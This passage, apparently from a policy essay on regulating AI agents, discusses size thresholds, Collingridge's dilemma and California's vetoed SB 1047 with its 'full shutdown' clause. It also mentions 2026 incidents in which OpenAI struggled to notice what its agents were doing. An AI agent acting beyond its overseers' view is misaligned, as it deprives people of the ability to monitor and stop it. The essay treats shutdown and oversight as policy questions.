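How much a size threshold distorts companies' decisions depends on where it is set. Few companies are close to earning $500 million a year from AI, so Anthropic's threshold would probably distort little. An exemption for agent vendors with fewer than 50 staff might affect a great many. ACT's proposal to base duties on an agent's authority avoids this problem, but a vendor might then split one powerful agent into several weaker ones to escape the stricter rules. To prevent this, regulators would have to count agents that work together as one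 system.

### Collingridge's dilemma and California's shutdown bill

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why both sides of the argument about timing have a point. Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change how it develops but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, the technology is harder to change because firms, customers and other technologies depend on the existing design.

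Agents seem to be partway between these stages. Their main dangers are now known, and the Model Context Protocol is already so widely used that changing a basic part of it would disrupt a lot of software. But nobody knows how often agents cause harm in ordinary use or which defences will work best in five years.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. For agents, this favours rules with a fixed review date and technical details in an annex that a regulator can update without a new law. It also favours requirements that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. A firm that never needs its protected log has wasted some storage, but a national identity register would be hard to dismantle once thousands of services relied on it.

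California came close to a binding shutdown rule in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any versions of it that the developer controlled. That limit mattered to developers of open models, who can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

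The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and Tech Policy Press later accused the company of proposing ideas it had helped defeat in California. In 2026, after the laboratory incidents, Newsom asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work.

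Supporters of early rules can fairly say that California lost two years, but it's less clear that the clause would have prevented much. OpenAI's main difficulty in July 2026 was noticing what its agents were doing, which a shutdown duty wouldn't have solved. The clause was also about stopping models, so a developer could have complied fully while the furniture maker's payments stayed in the bank's queue. But it didn't prescribe a method, so it wouldn't have tied developers to a particular design.

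### What evidence would change minds

The case for binding rules now would be weaker if most vendors adopted the basic controls without being required to. Regular surveys like the one of device makers could measure adoption, provided that testers checked the products instead of relying on what vendors say. The case for early rules would also be weaker if many small developers left the market while certified agents had as many serious failures as uncertified ones.

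The case for delaying binding rules would weaken if ordinary products kept failing for reasons that security specialists have understood for decades, such as shared keys or permissions far wider than the task requires. The need to experiment with new defences does little to justify leaving out established ones. The case would also weaken if a narrow standard proved inexpensive to meet. A regulator could find out by paying a few dozen small developers to go through a draft test and recording the hours and money it took.

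The main question for supporters of outcome rules is whether the tests work. Several laboratories could test the same agents independently. If an agent passed in one laboratory and failed in another, or passed every test and then failed in use, regulators might still have to prescribe some methods.

China's planned standard may provide the best comparison, because it would apply to agents offered to the public but probably not to those that firms build for their own staff. Researchers could track failures, prices and new products in both groups before and after the standard takes effect. The groups face different users and attackers, so researchers would have to compare the changes in each group. They would also need incident reports from before the start date, so someone has to start collecting them by 2027.
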